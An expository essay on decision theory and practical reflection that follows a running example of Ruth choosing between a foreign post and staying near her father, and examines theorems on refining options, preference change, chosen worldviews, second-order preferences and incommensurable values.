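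The framework also gives probabilities to Ruth's own acts, including the probability that, if she stays, she will stay in one way rather than another. London and Mohseni's theorem depends on such probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that nobody can make sense of them, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often requires them.

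### The theorem and its proof

An agent in the model starts with a list of acts. To refine an act A, she thinks of two propositions, B₁ and B₂, that she hadn't considered before, exactly one of which is true whenever A is. She then replaces A on the list with "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". She can divide an act into more than two by repeating the step. If she suspects that there are acts she hasn't thought of, she can put "something else" on the list and refine that.

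Ruth must decide whether to refine before she knows what distinctions she will come up with. London and Mohseni therefore give her probabilities for how the refinement might turn out. These concern the utilities u₁ and u₂ that she will assign to the two finer acts, and the probability q that she would do A in the first of the two ways. Her expectations have to meet two conditions:

- *Refinement reflection principle*: this is the reflection principle of the learning model, applied to refinement. If U₀(A) is her present utility for A, then U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].
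- *Refinement uncertainty*: she thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

By the theorem, if she refines the act she currently ranks highest and both conditions hold, the best act on her new list has strictly greater expected utility than the best act on her old one.

To prove this, suppose A is the best act on the old list. The best act on the new list is at least as good as the better of the two versions of A, which has utility max(u₁, u₂). The larger of two numbers is never smaller than a weighted average of them, and it is strictly larger if the numbers differ and both have positive weight. Since Ruth thinks that u₁ and u₂ may differ, E[max(u₁, u₂)] is greater than E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]. By the reflection principle, the latter is U₀(A), the utility of her best act before she refined it.

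For example, Ruth values staying at 50 and the post at 44. She has been thinking of staying as a single option, but she could stay in her full-time job or go part-time and spend more of the week with her father. At the moment, if she stays, she thinks she is equally likely to end up doing either. She doesn't know what she will make of the difference when she thinks about it:

| What she finds | Probability | Full-time | Part-time | Average | Better version |
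|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with her father matters more | 0.25 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Her work matters more | 0.25 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| It makes no difference | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The average is 50 in every row, so her expectations satisfy the reflection principle. The better version is worth 70 half the time and 50 half the time, or 60 on average. Refining is therefore worth 10 to her, before subtracting any contemplation cost. In the learning model, thinking was worth nothing unless it might change her choice between staying and going. Here, she stays whatever she finds, but she still gains because she can choose the better version of staying.

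There is no such guarantee for acts she ranks lower. If she refined the post and could find only versions worth 48 and 40, she would still stay and gain nothing.

### When to stop

If refining had no cost, Ruth would have reason to continue for as long as she thought another distinction might matter, and she might never answer the letter. London and Mohseni therefore add a fixed contemplation cost, *c*, for each refinement. They assume that the expected gain shrinks with every refinement and approaches zero, and prove that she should keep refining as long as the expected gain from the next refinement is at least *c*. If the expected gains are 10, 4 and 1, and *c* is 2, she should refine twice, for an expected gain of 10 after subtracting the contemplation costs.

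The assumption that gains shrink is not always realistic, because some distinctions are useless until one has drawn another. Ruth may see little difference between full-time and part-time work until she also distinguishes between nursing her father herself and keeping him company while somebody else does the nursing. Suppose the expected gains are 1 and then 10, and each refinement has a disutility of 2. Under the rule, she would not make the first refinement, although making both would leave her 7 better off. She also has to estimate the gain from distinctions she hasn't yet thought of, which is hardest at the beginning.

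### Conflicts between values and between people

Refinement can also help someone who can't say how much one value counts against another, a problem that Levi studied. Suppose Ruth scores her options separately for interesting work and for time with her father. Staying scores 30 for work and 80 for time with her father, and going scores 80 and 20. Then she realises that she could run a research project for the foreign hospital from home, which scores 85 for both. She can choose this without deciding how much interesting work matters compared with time with her father.

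London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of leading to an option that is best on every count. However, they assume that the agent already gives positive probability to a range of outcomes in which such an option exists. The theorem adds little to this assumption and gives no reason to expect the probability to be high.

In their main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild, and both claim it. At first they can see only two possibilities, dividing the orange or fighting over it, and anything one gains the other loses. After some thought or conversation, the arborist realises she wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker realises he wants the rind, for his pastries. One way of dividing the orange is to give her all the seeds and him all the rind. If neither cares about anything else, this is worth twice as much to each as half an orange.

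The general result concerns two people in symmetrical positions who share something with two parts. They settle on the division proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. London and Mohseni conclude that if the two people satisfy the reflection principle and might turn out to weigh the parts differently, they can both expect to gain by bargaining over the parts separately. But the proof relies on the claim that nobody becomes worse off under Nash's solution when more agreements become possible, which is false in general.

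Suppose the arborist wants only the seeds, while the baker gives the seeds three quarters of the weight and the rind a quarter. Each values a part in proportion to how much of it they get, and for each, a fight would be as bad as getting the whole orange would be good. Halving the orange is worth 0.5 to each. If they bargain over the parts, Nash's solution gives the arborist five sixths of the seeds and the baker everything else, which is worth 0.83 to the arborist but only 0.375 to the baker. (London and Mohseni require slightly diminishing returns, but these would barely change the figures.) Both might still have expected to gain before they knew their weights.

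A further theorem concerns games in which two players have two acts each and one player's gain always equals the other's loss. If one player refines an act, the highest total payoff in any equilibrium rises above zero in expectation. The proof assumes that the players have the same beliefs about the refinement, that these beliefs are symmetric between the two finer acts, and that surprises that are good for one player don't tend to be bad for the other. This last condition excludes games such as chess and poker, whose rules keep the total at zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the player who refines will gain, because it concerns only the total.

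### Does the gain come from values or from options?

Ruth gained 10 because she could choose between full-time and part-time work. Suppose she had instead divided staying according to whether her father remains well, which is worth 70, or declines, which is worth 30. She can't choose between these outcomes, so if they are equally likely, staying is still worth 50. The theorem doesn't cover this division, because it requires both parts of a refined act to be acts. Yet much of people's reflection on their values concerns outcomes they can't choose between.

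Thinking about such outcomes can still help Ruth if it might lead her to take the post instead, but that gain comes from learning her tastes, and the learning model already covers it. The gain that London and Mohseni guarantee depends on having more acts to choose from.

Ruth could also make that gain without learning anything about her values. She might know exactly how much she values an extra day a week with her father but not know that her hospital offers part-time contracts. When a colleague mentions them, her list of acts grows just as it would have if she had thought of part-time work herself. The theorem applies to both cases, so it is at least as much about finding options as about clarifying values.

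It may not be possible to separate refining one's options completely from refining what one values in them. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that what people value depends partly on how they divide up the possibilities. She imagines Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes she should keep meat and dairy separate, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she might eat something different if she asked "spicy or not?" Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her former religious life.

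Aronowitz supports this with psychological research suggesting that people's current goals don't fully explain how they divide what happens into events. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely than the German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which is also when French speakers tend to use a new verb. This is evidence that language habits affect how people make these divisions, but it doesn't show that the divisions are values. Aronowitz knows of no study testing whether abandoned values survive in this way.

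If that is right, Ruth is already expressing a value when she divides the ways of staying by how much she would see her father. She could have divided them by salary, or by what her neighbours would think. According to the theorem, she gains from any division that might matter to her, but it doesn't help her choose one. If, like Masha, she kept drawing distinctions from a way of life she had rejected, she might refine her options for a long time without reaching what she now cares about.

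### Free information and free thought

London and Mohseni present their theorem as a counterpart to one that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to Good's theorem, an agent who can get free information before choosing can expect to do at least as well by getting it, and better if it might change her choice. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. If the agent chooses now, she has to pick the same act whatever she would have learned, so the most she can expect is the highest of the acts' average utilities. If she waits, she can pick the best act for each thing she might learn, so she can expect the average of the highest utilities, which can't be lower.

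Skyrms shows that the theorem also applies when an agent will only think and not observe anything new, provided she regards the coming change in her beliefs as learning. This implies that her present probabilities equal those she expects to have afterwards, which is the reflection principle again, applied to beliefs. London and Mohseni's agent also expects to add acts to her list, so they can promise a strict gain even if she is certain to stay.

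Good's theorem assumes that getting the information doesn't change what the acts are worth. Skyrms illustrates this with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. In the online essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography would rather not find out who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. Reflection can spoil an option too. If Ruth works out how many afternoons with her father she would give up for a higher salary, she may enjoy those afternoons less.

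Skyrms also points out that Good's theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory, which is the framework London and Mohseni use. In that theory, the utility of an act depends on what the act is evidence for as well as on what it causes. Skyrms shows this failure with a version of Newcomb's problem. A fairly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. She offers to let you look inside the closed box first. You know that if you look, you will take both boxes whatever you see. Looking is therefore evidence that the closed box is empty, and someone who follows Jeffrey's theory will refuse to look.

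London and Mohseni avoid this problem by comparing Ruth's best act before refinement with her best act afterwards, without giving a utility to refining itself. But in Jeffrey's framework, "Ruth thinks it over" is a proposition and has a utility like any other. If she believes that a devoted daughter wouldn't need to think over whether to leave her father, then thinking it over is bad news about what kind of daughter she is. Refining might then have a lower utility than not refining, even if it took no effort.

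People whose preferences are vague pose another difficulty. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. London and Mohseni's proof starts from a precise utility for the best act, so it wouldn't apply to Ruth if she could say only that staying is worth between 40 and 60, even though she might then have more reason to reflect than someone with precise utilities.

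### When the reflection principle is reasonable

Without the reflection principle, refinement can make Ruth worse off. Suppose thinking about the details of staying will make her dissatisfied with every version of it, lowering all the utilities in the table by 15. Half the time she will have one version worth 55 and another worth 15, and will choose the first. Otherwise both versions will be worth 35, and she will take the post, which is worth 44. Her expected utility is then 49.5, slightly less than the 50 she would have had without thinking. The principle is reasonable, as before, if thinking only reveals drawbacks that staying always had, but the theorem doesn't apply if the thinking itself causes her dissatisfaction.

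Philosophers have discussed a similar question about awareness growth, which occurs when someone starts to consider possibilities she had left out. As London and Mohseni explain, Richard Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, models it as either dividing possibilities she already recognised or adding new ones. He requires the relative probabilities of the old possibilities to stay the same, a rule known as reverse Bayesianism.

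In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, but defend a weaker rule for people who expect their awareness to grow. They imagine someone deciding whether to go to the beach. She gives a probability of 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some other weather that she hasn't thought of. She expects that once she has identified the other weather, her probabilities for sun and cloud will be either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal probability. Her expected probability for each is still 0.4, as the weaker rule requires. But she violates reverse Bayesianism, because she now thinks sun and cloud equally likely and is certain that she will come to think one of them three times as likely as the other.

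Steele and Stefánsson propose a similar principle for preferences. If someone predicts that she will become more aware without changing in any other way, she shouldn't predict that she will reverse her ranking of two acts. Suppose she prefers the beach now but expects to prefer staying at home once she is more aware. She should then be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home, and so to stop herself from acting on a better understanding.

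They accept that binding oneself can sometimes be rational. For example, a father exhausted by small children may have a vasectomy because he expects to want another child once his memory of the sleepless nights fades. They also take a person's fundamental values as given throughout the book and exclude experiences that transform them. Their argument therefore supports London and Mohseni's principle only if reflection leaves Ruth's fundamental values unchanged. London and Mohseni are inconsistent about whether it does. They describe refinement as the "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses", but they also write that inquiry "can alter values themselves".

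Ruth may also doubt that she reflects well. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that rationality can require people to refuse free and relevant information if they aren't certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. If Ruth suspects that she talks herself into whatever is convenient, she has a similar reason to be wary of thinking for a long time.

It's also unclear whether Ruth can assign probabilities to the results of distinctions she hasn't yet drawn. The economist Evan Piermont argues that people who are unaware of some of their options show patterns of preference that no model of uncertainty, however complex, can capture. Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic. They argue that people can use past experience to predict how becoming aware of something new will affect their opinions about things they already recognise, even if they don't know what the new thing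 will be. Ruth may know that thinking a plan over has usually led her to a better way of carrying it out. This gives her some reason to refine, but it doesn't give her figures as precise as those in the table.

### Refine, then maximise

London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages: "refine, then maximize". They write that an agent who directly maximises her current utility function is "strictly dominated" by one who refines first. In decision theory, one option usually dominates another if it is no worse whatever happens and sometimes better. But the theorem compares only averages. If refining takes effort, Ruth has an even chance of making that effort and finding that the distinction makes no difference, in which case she would have done better to maximise directly.

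It is also not clear that refining has to come first. Suppose Ruth finds that part-time work is worth 70 and full-time work 30. Staying is worth 50 to her only while she thinks she is equally likely to do either. Once she has decided to go part-time, it is worth 70. She can foresee this before she begins, so if she is sure to think about her hours before settling them, staying is already worth 60 to her on average.

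The reflection principle must therefore refer to the moment after she has valued the two versions but before she has chosen between them. The gain of 10 is the advantage of thinking about her hours at some point rather than never. If her hospital will let her choose her hours next year, she can turn down the post today and refine later. Refining first matters if her choice today would rule out some of the versions, or if thinking about them might lead her to take the post after all.

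Ruth also maximises expected utility when she decides whether to refine, just as she did when she decided how long to think in the learning model. London and Mohseni have shown that a decision model with a fixed list of acts leaves out the option of describing those acts in more detail, which is often worth taking. But an agent who includes that option on her list can follow the ordinary theory throughout.

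It is less clear in their model whether reflection uncovers a utility function that Ruth already has. They begin with an ideal agent who has a utility for every proposition, however fine, and they define an ordinary agent's utilities as the part of this complete function that covers her coarser propositions. Taken literally, this would mean that Ruth's present utility for staying is already correct and that she only has to discover the utilities of its versions. But the reflection principle allows her utility for staying to rise or fall when she refines it, as long as she doesn't expect it to change on average. The proof requires only that Ruth will assign utilities to the two versions once she has thought about them, not that she already has a complete function, so it applies whether she discovers that part-time work is worth 70 to her or decides that it is.

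## Reflection as forming or choosing preferences

Suppose that when the letter comes, Ruth thinks only about the work and wants to go. A few days later it strikes her that she would be living far from her ageing father, and now she wants to stay. She has known all along how old he is and where he lives, and she hasn't thought of a new way of going or staying. On the learning view, she has discovered something about tastes she already had. Some economists and philosophers think her preferences themselves can change in such a case, and have built models of how this happens.

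### Weighing attributes

These models assume that people prefer one thing to another because of its attributes. Decision analysts make the same assumption when they use multi-attribute utility theory. As Schwarz explains in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, this theory represents an option as a list of attributes and treats combinations of attributes as what a person ultimately cares about. In the simplest version, the person scores each option on each attribute, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects how much the attribute matters, and adds up the results.

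Ruth earlier gave staying 30 for interesting work and 80 for time with her father, and gave going 80 and 20. If *w* is the weight of work and 1 − *w* the weight of time with her father, staying is worth 30*w* + 80(1 − *w*) and going is worth 80*w* + 20(1 − *w*). With a weight of 0.7 on work, going scores 62 and staying 45. With a weight of 0.4, staying scores 60 and going 44. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.55.

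On this account, Ruth reflects to settle *w*. Analysts have methods for eliciting such weights, but the theory doesn't describe how she comes to have them. Adding the scores also assumes that the value of time with her father doesn't depend on her work, which is doubtful if an absorbing job would leave her too distracted to enjoy his company.

### Letting a property count

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, keep the idea that preferences depend on properties, but let the relevant properties vary. In their model, only some of the options' properties motivate a person at any moment, and the set of these properties is her *motivational state*, M. For example, someone who has had gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

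The person also has a *weighing relation*, which ranks bundles of properties and stays the same when M changes. She compares two options by looking only at the properties in M that each one has, and prefers the option with the higher-ranked bundle. In symbols, she finds *x* at least as good as *y* in state M if and only if

{P in M : *x* has P} ≥ {P in M : *y* has P},

where ≥ is the weighing relation.

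Suppose two properties can motivate Ruth, "interesting work" and "near ageing parents". The post has only the first and staying has only the second. Her weighing relation puts both together at the top, followed by "near ageing parents" alone, "interesting work" alone, and neither. Her preference then depends on her motivational state:

| What motivates Ruth | What counts for going | What counts for staying | Her preference |
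|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting work | Interesting work | Nothing | Go |
| Interesting work and near ageing parents | Interesting work | Near ageing parents | Stay |
| Near ageing parents | Nothing | Near ageing parents | Stay |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Indifferent |

The first row describes her state when the letter came, and the second describes her state once "near ageing parents" began to count. Her preference reversed, although she weighs the two properties exactly as she did before.

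Dietrich and List justify this structure with two axioms about how preferences vary between motivational states:

- *Only motivating properties matter*: if two options have the same motivating properties, the person is indifferent between them.
- *Absent properties change nothing*: if more properties start to motivate her, but neither of two options has any of them, her preference between those options stays the same.

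They assume that she has a complete and transitive ranking in every state, and that if two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state containing only the properties common to both. They prove that her preferences then satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates her rankings in all states. This relation is unique for every pair of bundles she ever has to compare.

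A stronger version of the second axiom would also cover new properties that both options have. Dietrich and List prove that if this version holds, and any part of a possible motivational state is itself a possible state, then the weighing relation is separable, so adding the same property to two bundles never changes their order. They don't generally defend the stronger axiom. Suppose both of Ruth's jobs involve long hours. Once the hours start to count, she may care less about living near her father, because she would hardly see him anyway.

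The theorem gives Ruth a ranking in each motivational state, but not a utility function, since Dietrich and List leave out risk. If we also had her preferences over lotteries, we could assign numbers to the bundles of properties, and these numbers could stay fixed while she reflected. This fits a reading Dietrich and List suggest of their theory, in which a person has stable preferences over options as she perceives them, and only her perception changes. Reflection would then affect how Ruth applies a utility function to going and staying, without determining the function.

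### Is this different from learning?

Dietrich and List argue that new information can't explain every change in preference, though an economist might say it explains Ruth's, perhaps because she learned how lonely her father would be. Updating probabilities can't introduce a possibility that a person was unaware of, as with Ruth's worry about her sister. Learning also tends to rule out possibilities permanently, whereas Ruth might want to stay after every Sunday visit to her father and want to leave again by Tuesday. Finally, a person with fixed preferences has no need to restrict her own future choices. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who won't enter a bar because he foresees that the attractions of wine will become salient inside and he will want to drink.

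These cases make it plausible that preferences can change without new evidence, but the man outside the bar is trying to avoid such a change, while Ruth may welcome hers. The theory describes temptation and reflection in the same way. To distinguish them, Dietrich and List propose comparing the properties that motivate a person with those that ought to, according to some normative standard. A theory of self-interest would count only properties that affect Ruth, while a utilitarian theory would also count her father's and sister's welfare. But if Ruth is asking which properties ought to count, she doesn't yet have the standard this comparison requires.

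### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property count. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. Their theory would predict your choice equally well if the colour of the cup were the only property that counted. If we say that a property counts when it is one of your reasons for your preference, we can no longer use the properties that count to explain what reasons are. It would also be unclear what attention has to do with whether a property counts.

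Dietrich and List concede part of this. They treat motivational salience as basic and leave it to psychology to say whether it consists in attention, understanding, emotion or simple awareness. They reply only to the worry that such a theory could explain anything. If we add a hypothesis about which circumstances produce which motivational states, we can test the theory and the hypothesis together. For example, we could predict that Ruth will want to stay whenever she has just seen her father. Even the hypothesis that at most three properties can motivate someone at once is testable, since it implies that she can sort her options into no more than eight levels.

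A defender could also look at more choices. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, count an attribute as relevant if a person isn't indifferent between two options that differ only in that attribute. If you don't care whether your coffee comes in a red cup or a blue one, colour isn't relevant. When no pair of options separates two attributes, they count both. This test answers the example of the cups if someone can offer the extra options, but it doesn't identify a person's reasons. Boissonnet and colleagues note that gender can be relevant to an employer's choices without the employer knowing it. Ruth could similarly find that her choices depend on a property she would never accept as a reason.

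Schwarz's other objection is that many reasons aren't properties of outcomes. If it is raining, that is a reason to carry an umbrella. But it rains whether or not you carry one, and you like the outcome because you stay dry and warm. The rain matters because it makes the umbrella a means of staying dry. Similarly, if Ruth's father has fallen twice this winter, his falls are a reason for her to stay because they make it more likely that he will need her, though she doesn't value the falls themselves.

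Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, count properties of the context as well as properties of the options, so they could include the rain. Schwarz considers this but still thinks the rain should be left out, because once we have described an outcome in enough detail to include being warm and dry, the rain adds nothing to its value. A better reply is to restrict the theory to what a person ultimately cares about, and to use her beliefs to explain why rain or a fall is a reason to act. Schwarz himself distinguishes these two roles for reasons. His objection then limits the theory without refuting it, but the limit matters here because the theory covers only part of what Ruth thinks about when she lists her reasons for staying.

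### Why would a property start to count?

Even with these replies, the theory takes Ruth's motivational state as an input. It predicts what she will prefer once her father counts, but doesn't explain why he began to count. Boissonnet and colleagues try to fill this gap by adding a *meta-preference*, a ranking of the possible sets of relevant attributes. Whenever a person becomes aware of some attributes, through conversation, education or introspection, she can decide whether each should be relevant. She chooses the highest-ranked set she can reach.

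The model proposed by Boissonnet and colleagues limits how people can change their minds. If Ruth starts counting her father's age in March, she can stop counting it in June only if she also changes the status of some other attribute that she left alone in March. Otherwise she would return to a set of attributes that she could have kept in March but rejected. The researchers regard someone who breaks this rule as having failed to deliberate consistently. The rule makes the model testable, but it seems too strict for someone who decides in haste and later reconsiders.

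In one version of the model, a person makes an attribute relevant only if doing so makes her best option look better. Boissonnet and colleagues show that two people who start out identical can then come to disagree. One voter watches a debate, comes to admire a candidate's strong convictions, and later hears that he is corrupt. She ignores the corruption because it would spoil her view of him. The other voter hears about the corruption first, counts it against him, and still prefers his opponent after watching the same debate. This is a plausible account of motivated reasoning, but the meta-preference does little more than protect a choice the voter has already made.

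In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli raise a problem for any model with a fixed weighing relation. They imagine a student who weighs mathematics as a drawback and a great teacher as an advantage. If physics has the mathematics and medicine has the great teacher, she can't come to prefer physics, whichever of these properties count. Yet people sometimes come to love mathematics, and Strohmaier and Messerli see no rule of rationality or known law of psychology that forbids it. Boissonnet and colleagues keep the ranking fixed mainly to make the model testable, since almost any series of choices would fit it if tastes for attributes could also change. That is a good reason for an economist studying choices to accept the restriction, but not a reason to think Ruth's reflection fits it.

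Strohmaier and Messerli add that the weighing relation is so much like a preference that the theory doesn't describe a change in anyone's most basic preferences. In their own account, an experience suggests a new preference, and the person adopts it if the experience's intensity is at least as great as her total commitment to the preferences she would have to give up. For example, two medical students might see a patient die without learning anything new. If the experience has an intensity of 7, a student whose commitment to medicine is 6 switches to physics, and one whose commitment is 8 stays in medicine. Commitment is distinct from strength of preference. Someone can be passionately in love this week and not the next, while hardly anyone would lose even the mild preference for $1,010 over $1,000. The account helps explain why the same event changes one person's preferences and not another's,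 but the new preference comes from the experience, and neither student has to deliberate.

### Choosing a worldview

In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) give the person a more active role. In their theory, she adopts a *worldview*, which shapes how she judges her experiences. Each worldview has its own utility function, and she takes these utilities into account when choosing between worldviews.

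Suppose Ruth could see her life as an adventure or as part of a family:

| Worldview | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure | 80 | 30 |
| Family | 20 | 70 |

She can also hold a mixture, in which case her utility for an action is the weighted average of its two utilities. Suppose the weight she now gives to adventure, α, is 0.45. Going is then worth 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 20 = 47 and staying is worth 52, so she would stay if she acted on her present outlook.

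In each period, she chooses her worldview for the next one. When the worldview she adopts is the one she will keep, she chooses the weight α′ that maximises

(1 − λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′)).

The terms have these meanings:

- z(α′) is the action she will take once she has the new worldview.
- U(α′, z(α′)) is the utility of that action as she will judge it then.
- U(α, z(α′)) is the utility of the same action as she judges it now.
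- λ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of her present judgement. The smaller it is, the greater her *mindset flexibility*, because she gives more weight to the way she will see things later.

If λ is 0.5, becoming fully adventurous is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 47 = 63.5 to Ruth, becoming fully family-minded is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 52 = 61, and keeping her mixed outlook is worth 52. She therefore adopts the adventurous worldview and goes, although her present outlook favours staying. If λ is 0.8, the first two figures become 53.6 and 55.6, so she becomes family-minded and stays.

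Ruth abandons the mixture in both cases. Bernheim and colleagues prove that, with two worldviews and two actions, a person will abandon a mixture whenever each worldview favours a different action and rates that action more highly than the other worldview does. If Ruth is going to live abroad, she will enjoy it most as a wholehearted adventurer. Making her outlook purer raises the first term of the formula and leaves the second unchanged, since she takes the same action. Which extreme she moves to depends on whether α is above or below a threshold of 0.4 when λ is 0.5, or 0.475 when λ is 0.8. Two people with almost the same mixed outlook can therefore move to opposite extremes. Someone who already holds one of the pure worldviews will never leave it if λ is high enough.

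The prediction is different if one worldview makes a person happier whatever she does. Suppose Ruth is wholly ambitious, so that going is worth 40 to her and staying 10, but a contented outlook would make going worth 60 and staying 80. With λ at 0.5, she does best to become contented in two steps. She first adopts a mixture with a weight of 0.4 on ambition, which makes going and staying equally good, and she still goes. In the next period she becomes fully contented and stays at home. The intermediate step gives her some of the benefits of contentment while still doing what her ambitious self approves of.

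This model comes closest to describing Ruth as choosing a utility function. It also departs from the reflection principle, since Ruth can foresee that going, which is worth 47 to her now, will be worth 80 once she has become adventurous. But she makes this change herself, so she is not ignoring any evidence about her present tastes.

The calculation raises the same problem of scale as averaging over states of mind, because the lottery method can't compare utilities between worldviews. So Bernheim and colleagues need these utilities to measure something comparable across worldviews, such as how satisfied she would feel.

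That raises a doubt about whether she is reflecting on her values at all. With λ at zero, she would adopt whichever outlook she expected to satisfy her most, regardless of what she cares about now. With a higher λ, her present outlook also counts, but the model doesn't specify how much weight it should have. Pettigrew treats this problem more generally as one of weighing past, present and future selves. The model also takes the available worldviews and their utilities as given. Ruth wants to know what she owes her father, and learning which answer would be more pleasant to believe doesn't answer that question.

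### Preferences over preferences

Ruth might judge an outlook by whether she approves of it, however pleasant it would be. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people can want to have certain desires, and called these wants *second-order desires*. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he doesn't want to take it. An unwilling addict, in contrast, wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. Frankfurt called this stronger kind of want a *second-order volition*, and thought that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

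Richard Jeffrey brought preferences about preferences into decision theory in 1974. He described a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. Jeffrey's framework can represent this easily because "I prefer abstaining" is a proposition, and any proposition can have a utility. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen proposed *meta-rankings*, which are rankings of whole preference rankings. Ruth might compare a ranking based on her own enjoyment with one based on her father's welfare and with the one she actually acts on. Her meta-ranking need not order every possible ranking.

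*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) formalizes this idea by representing an act of choosing as a pair (*x*, A), where A is a menu and *x* is the option chosen from it. Ji first considers a person who cares only about such acts and not about their outcomes. His main axiom, *Relativity*, requires that for any two menus, some choice from one is exactly as good as some choice from the other. The thought is that a person can choose well from a bad menu and badly from a good one. For example, a poor person who gives $100 to charity may deserve more praise than a rich person who gives the same amount.

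With some more standard axioms, this yields the representation

V(*x*, A) = *v*(*x*) − *v*(*r*(A)).

Here *v* is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for the preferences the person thinks she ideally ought to have, and *r*(A) is the option on the menu against which she judges her choice. Suppose Ruth thinks she ought to prefer staying, with *v* at 70 for staying and 50 for going. If she judges herself against the worse option, staying is worth 20, which we can think of as pride, and going is worth 0. If she judges herself against the better option, staying is worth 0 and going is worth −20, which is more like guilt. If she had never received the letter, staying would have been her only option, and it would have been worth 0 on either basis.

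Ji also considers people who feel pride only when their ideals conflict with how they expect themselves to behave. If Ruth expects to give in and go, she can be proud of staying. But if the foreign hospital lets her run the research project from home, she would both ideally prefer that option and expect herself to choose it, so the choice is obvious and she takes no pride in it. The best act of choosing may therefore be available only when the best outcome is unavailable. Ji extends the model to people who also care about outcomes, for whom the better outcome may outweigh the lost pride.

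For Ji, to prefer a preference is to prefer behaving as if one had it. This leaves out some of what Frankfurt meant. If Ruth stays willingly but keeps longing for the post, she has behaved as she thinks she should, but she may still wish she wanted something else. Ji notes a similar difference between wanting one's husband to choose to wash the dishes and wanting him not to dislike washing them.

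If the axioms hold, an observer could in principle work out Ruth's ideal utility function from her preferences over acts of choosing. But she must have her ideals before the model can represent them. When she asks whether the wish to live abroad is still hers, she might arrive at a second-order preference, and she could then question that too. Perhaps she wants to be a devoted daughter only because her neighbours expect it. Strohmaier and Messerli report that Till Grüne-Yanoff and Sven Ove Hansson, who study the logic of preference change, question whether second-order preferences are stable enough to constrain how other preferences change. If Ruth's idea of the daughter she ought to be shifts whenever her wish to go abroad grows stronger, she can't use it as a fixed standard for judging that wish.

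## When reflection leaves values unranked or leads to more than one answer

The learning, refinement and preference-formation models mostly assume that once Ruth has thought for long enough, she will prefer the post, prefer staying or be indifferent between them. But she might think carefully, make no mistakes, and still not know how much adventure should count against family. Suppose she scores both options out of ten:

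| | Adventure | Family |
|---|---|---|
| The post | 9 | 2 |
| Staying | 3 | 7 |

If we weight these scores as before, with *w* as the weight of adventure and 1 − *w* as the weight of family, the post is worth 2 + 7*w* and staying is worth 7 − 4*w*. These are equal when *w* is 5/11, or about 0.45. Staying ranks higher below that weight, and the post ranks higher above it. Ruth is sure that the weight of adventure should be from 0.3 to 0.6, but she finds every weight in that range acceptable. At 0.3, staying beats the post by 5.8 to 4.1, while at 0.6 the post beats staying by 6.2 to 4.6, so she has no settled ranking of the two.

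On the learning view, one of these weights is really hers. If she thought every weight in the range equally likely, she would use the average, 0.45. Staying would then be worth 5.2 and the post 5.15, so she ought to stay. This answer is very definite given how little she knows, and it depends on there being a true weight for her to be uncertain about.

### Choosing before the conflict is settled

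In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi denies that there is always a single ranking behind a person's conflicting values. He argues that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values, and that a rational choice then must be *admissible* but need not be best. According to London and Mohseni, Levi thinks such conflict can arise because a person lacks the time to reconcile her values, or because there is no single correct rate at which to exchange one for another. They add that some moral theories forbid the exchange. A Kantian, for example, may hold that putting a price on a person violates her dignity, so Ruth might refuse on principle to say how much salary would make up for leaving her father.

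Levi's procedure starts with the weightings that Ruth hasn't ruled out, which he calls permissible. If she permits two weightings, she must also permit every compromise between them, so her range from 0.3 to 0.6 has no gaps. An option is admissible if it is best on at least one permissible weighting. Both the post and staying are admissible.

Now suppose the foreign hospital also offers a one-year post, which scores 5 for adventure and 5 for family and is therefore worth 5 on every weighting. It beats the three-year post if *w* is low and beats staying if *w* is high. But at every weight either staying or the three-year post is worth at least 5.18, so the one-year post is never the best of the three and Levi's rule excludes it. Ruth could take it under a more permissive rule that excludes an option only if a single alternative beats it on every weighting.

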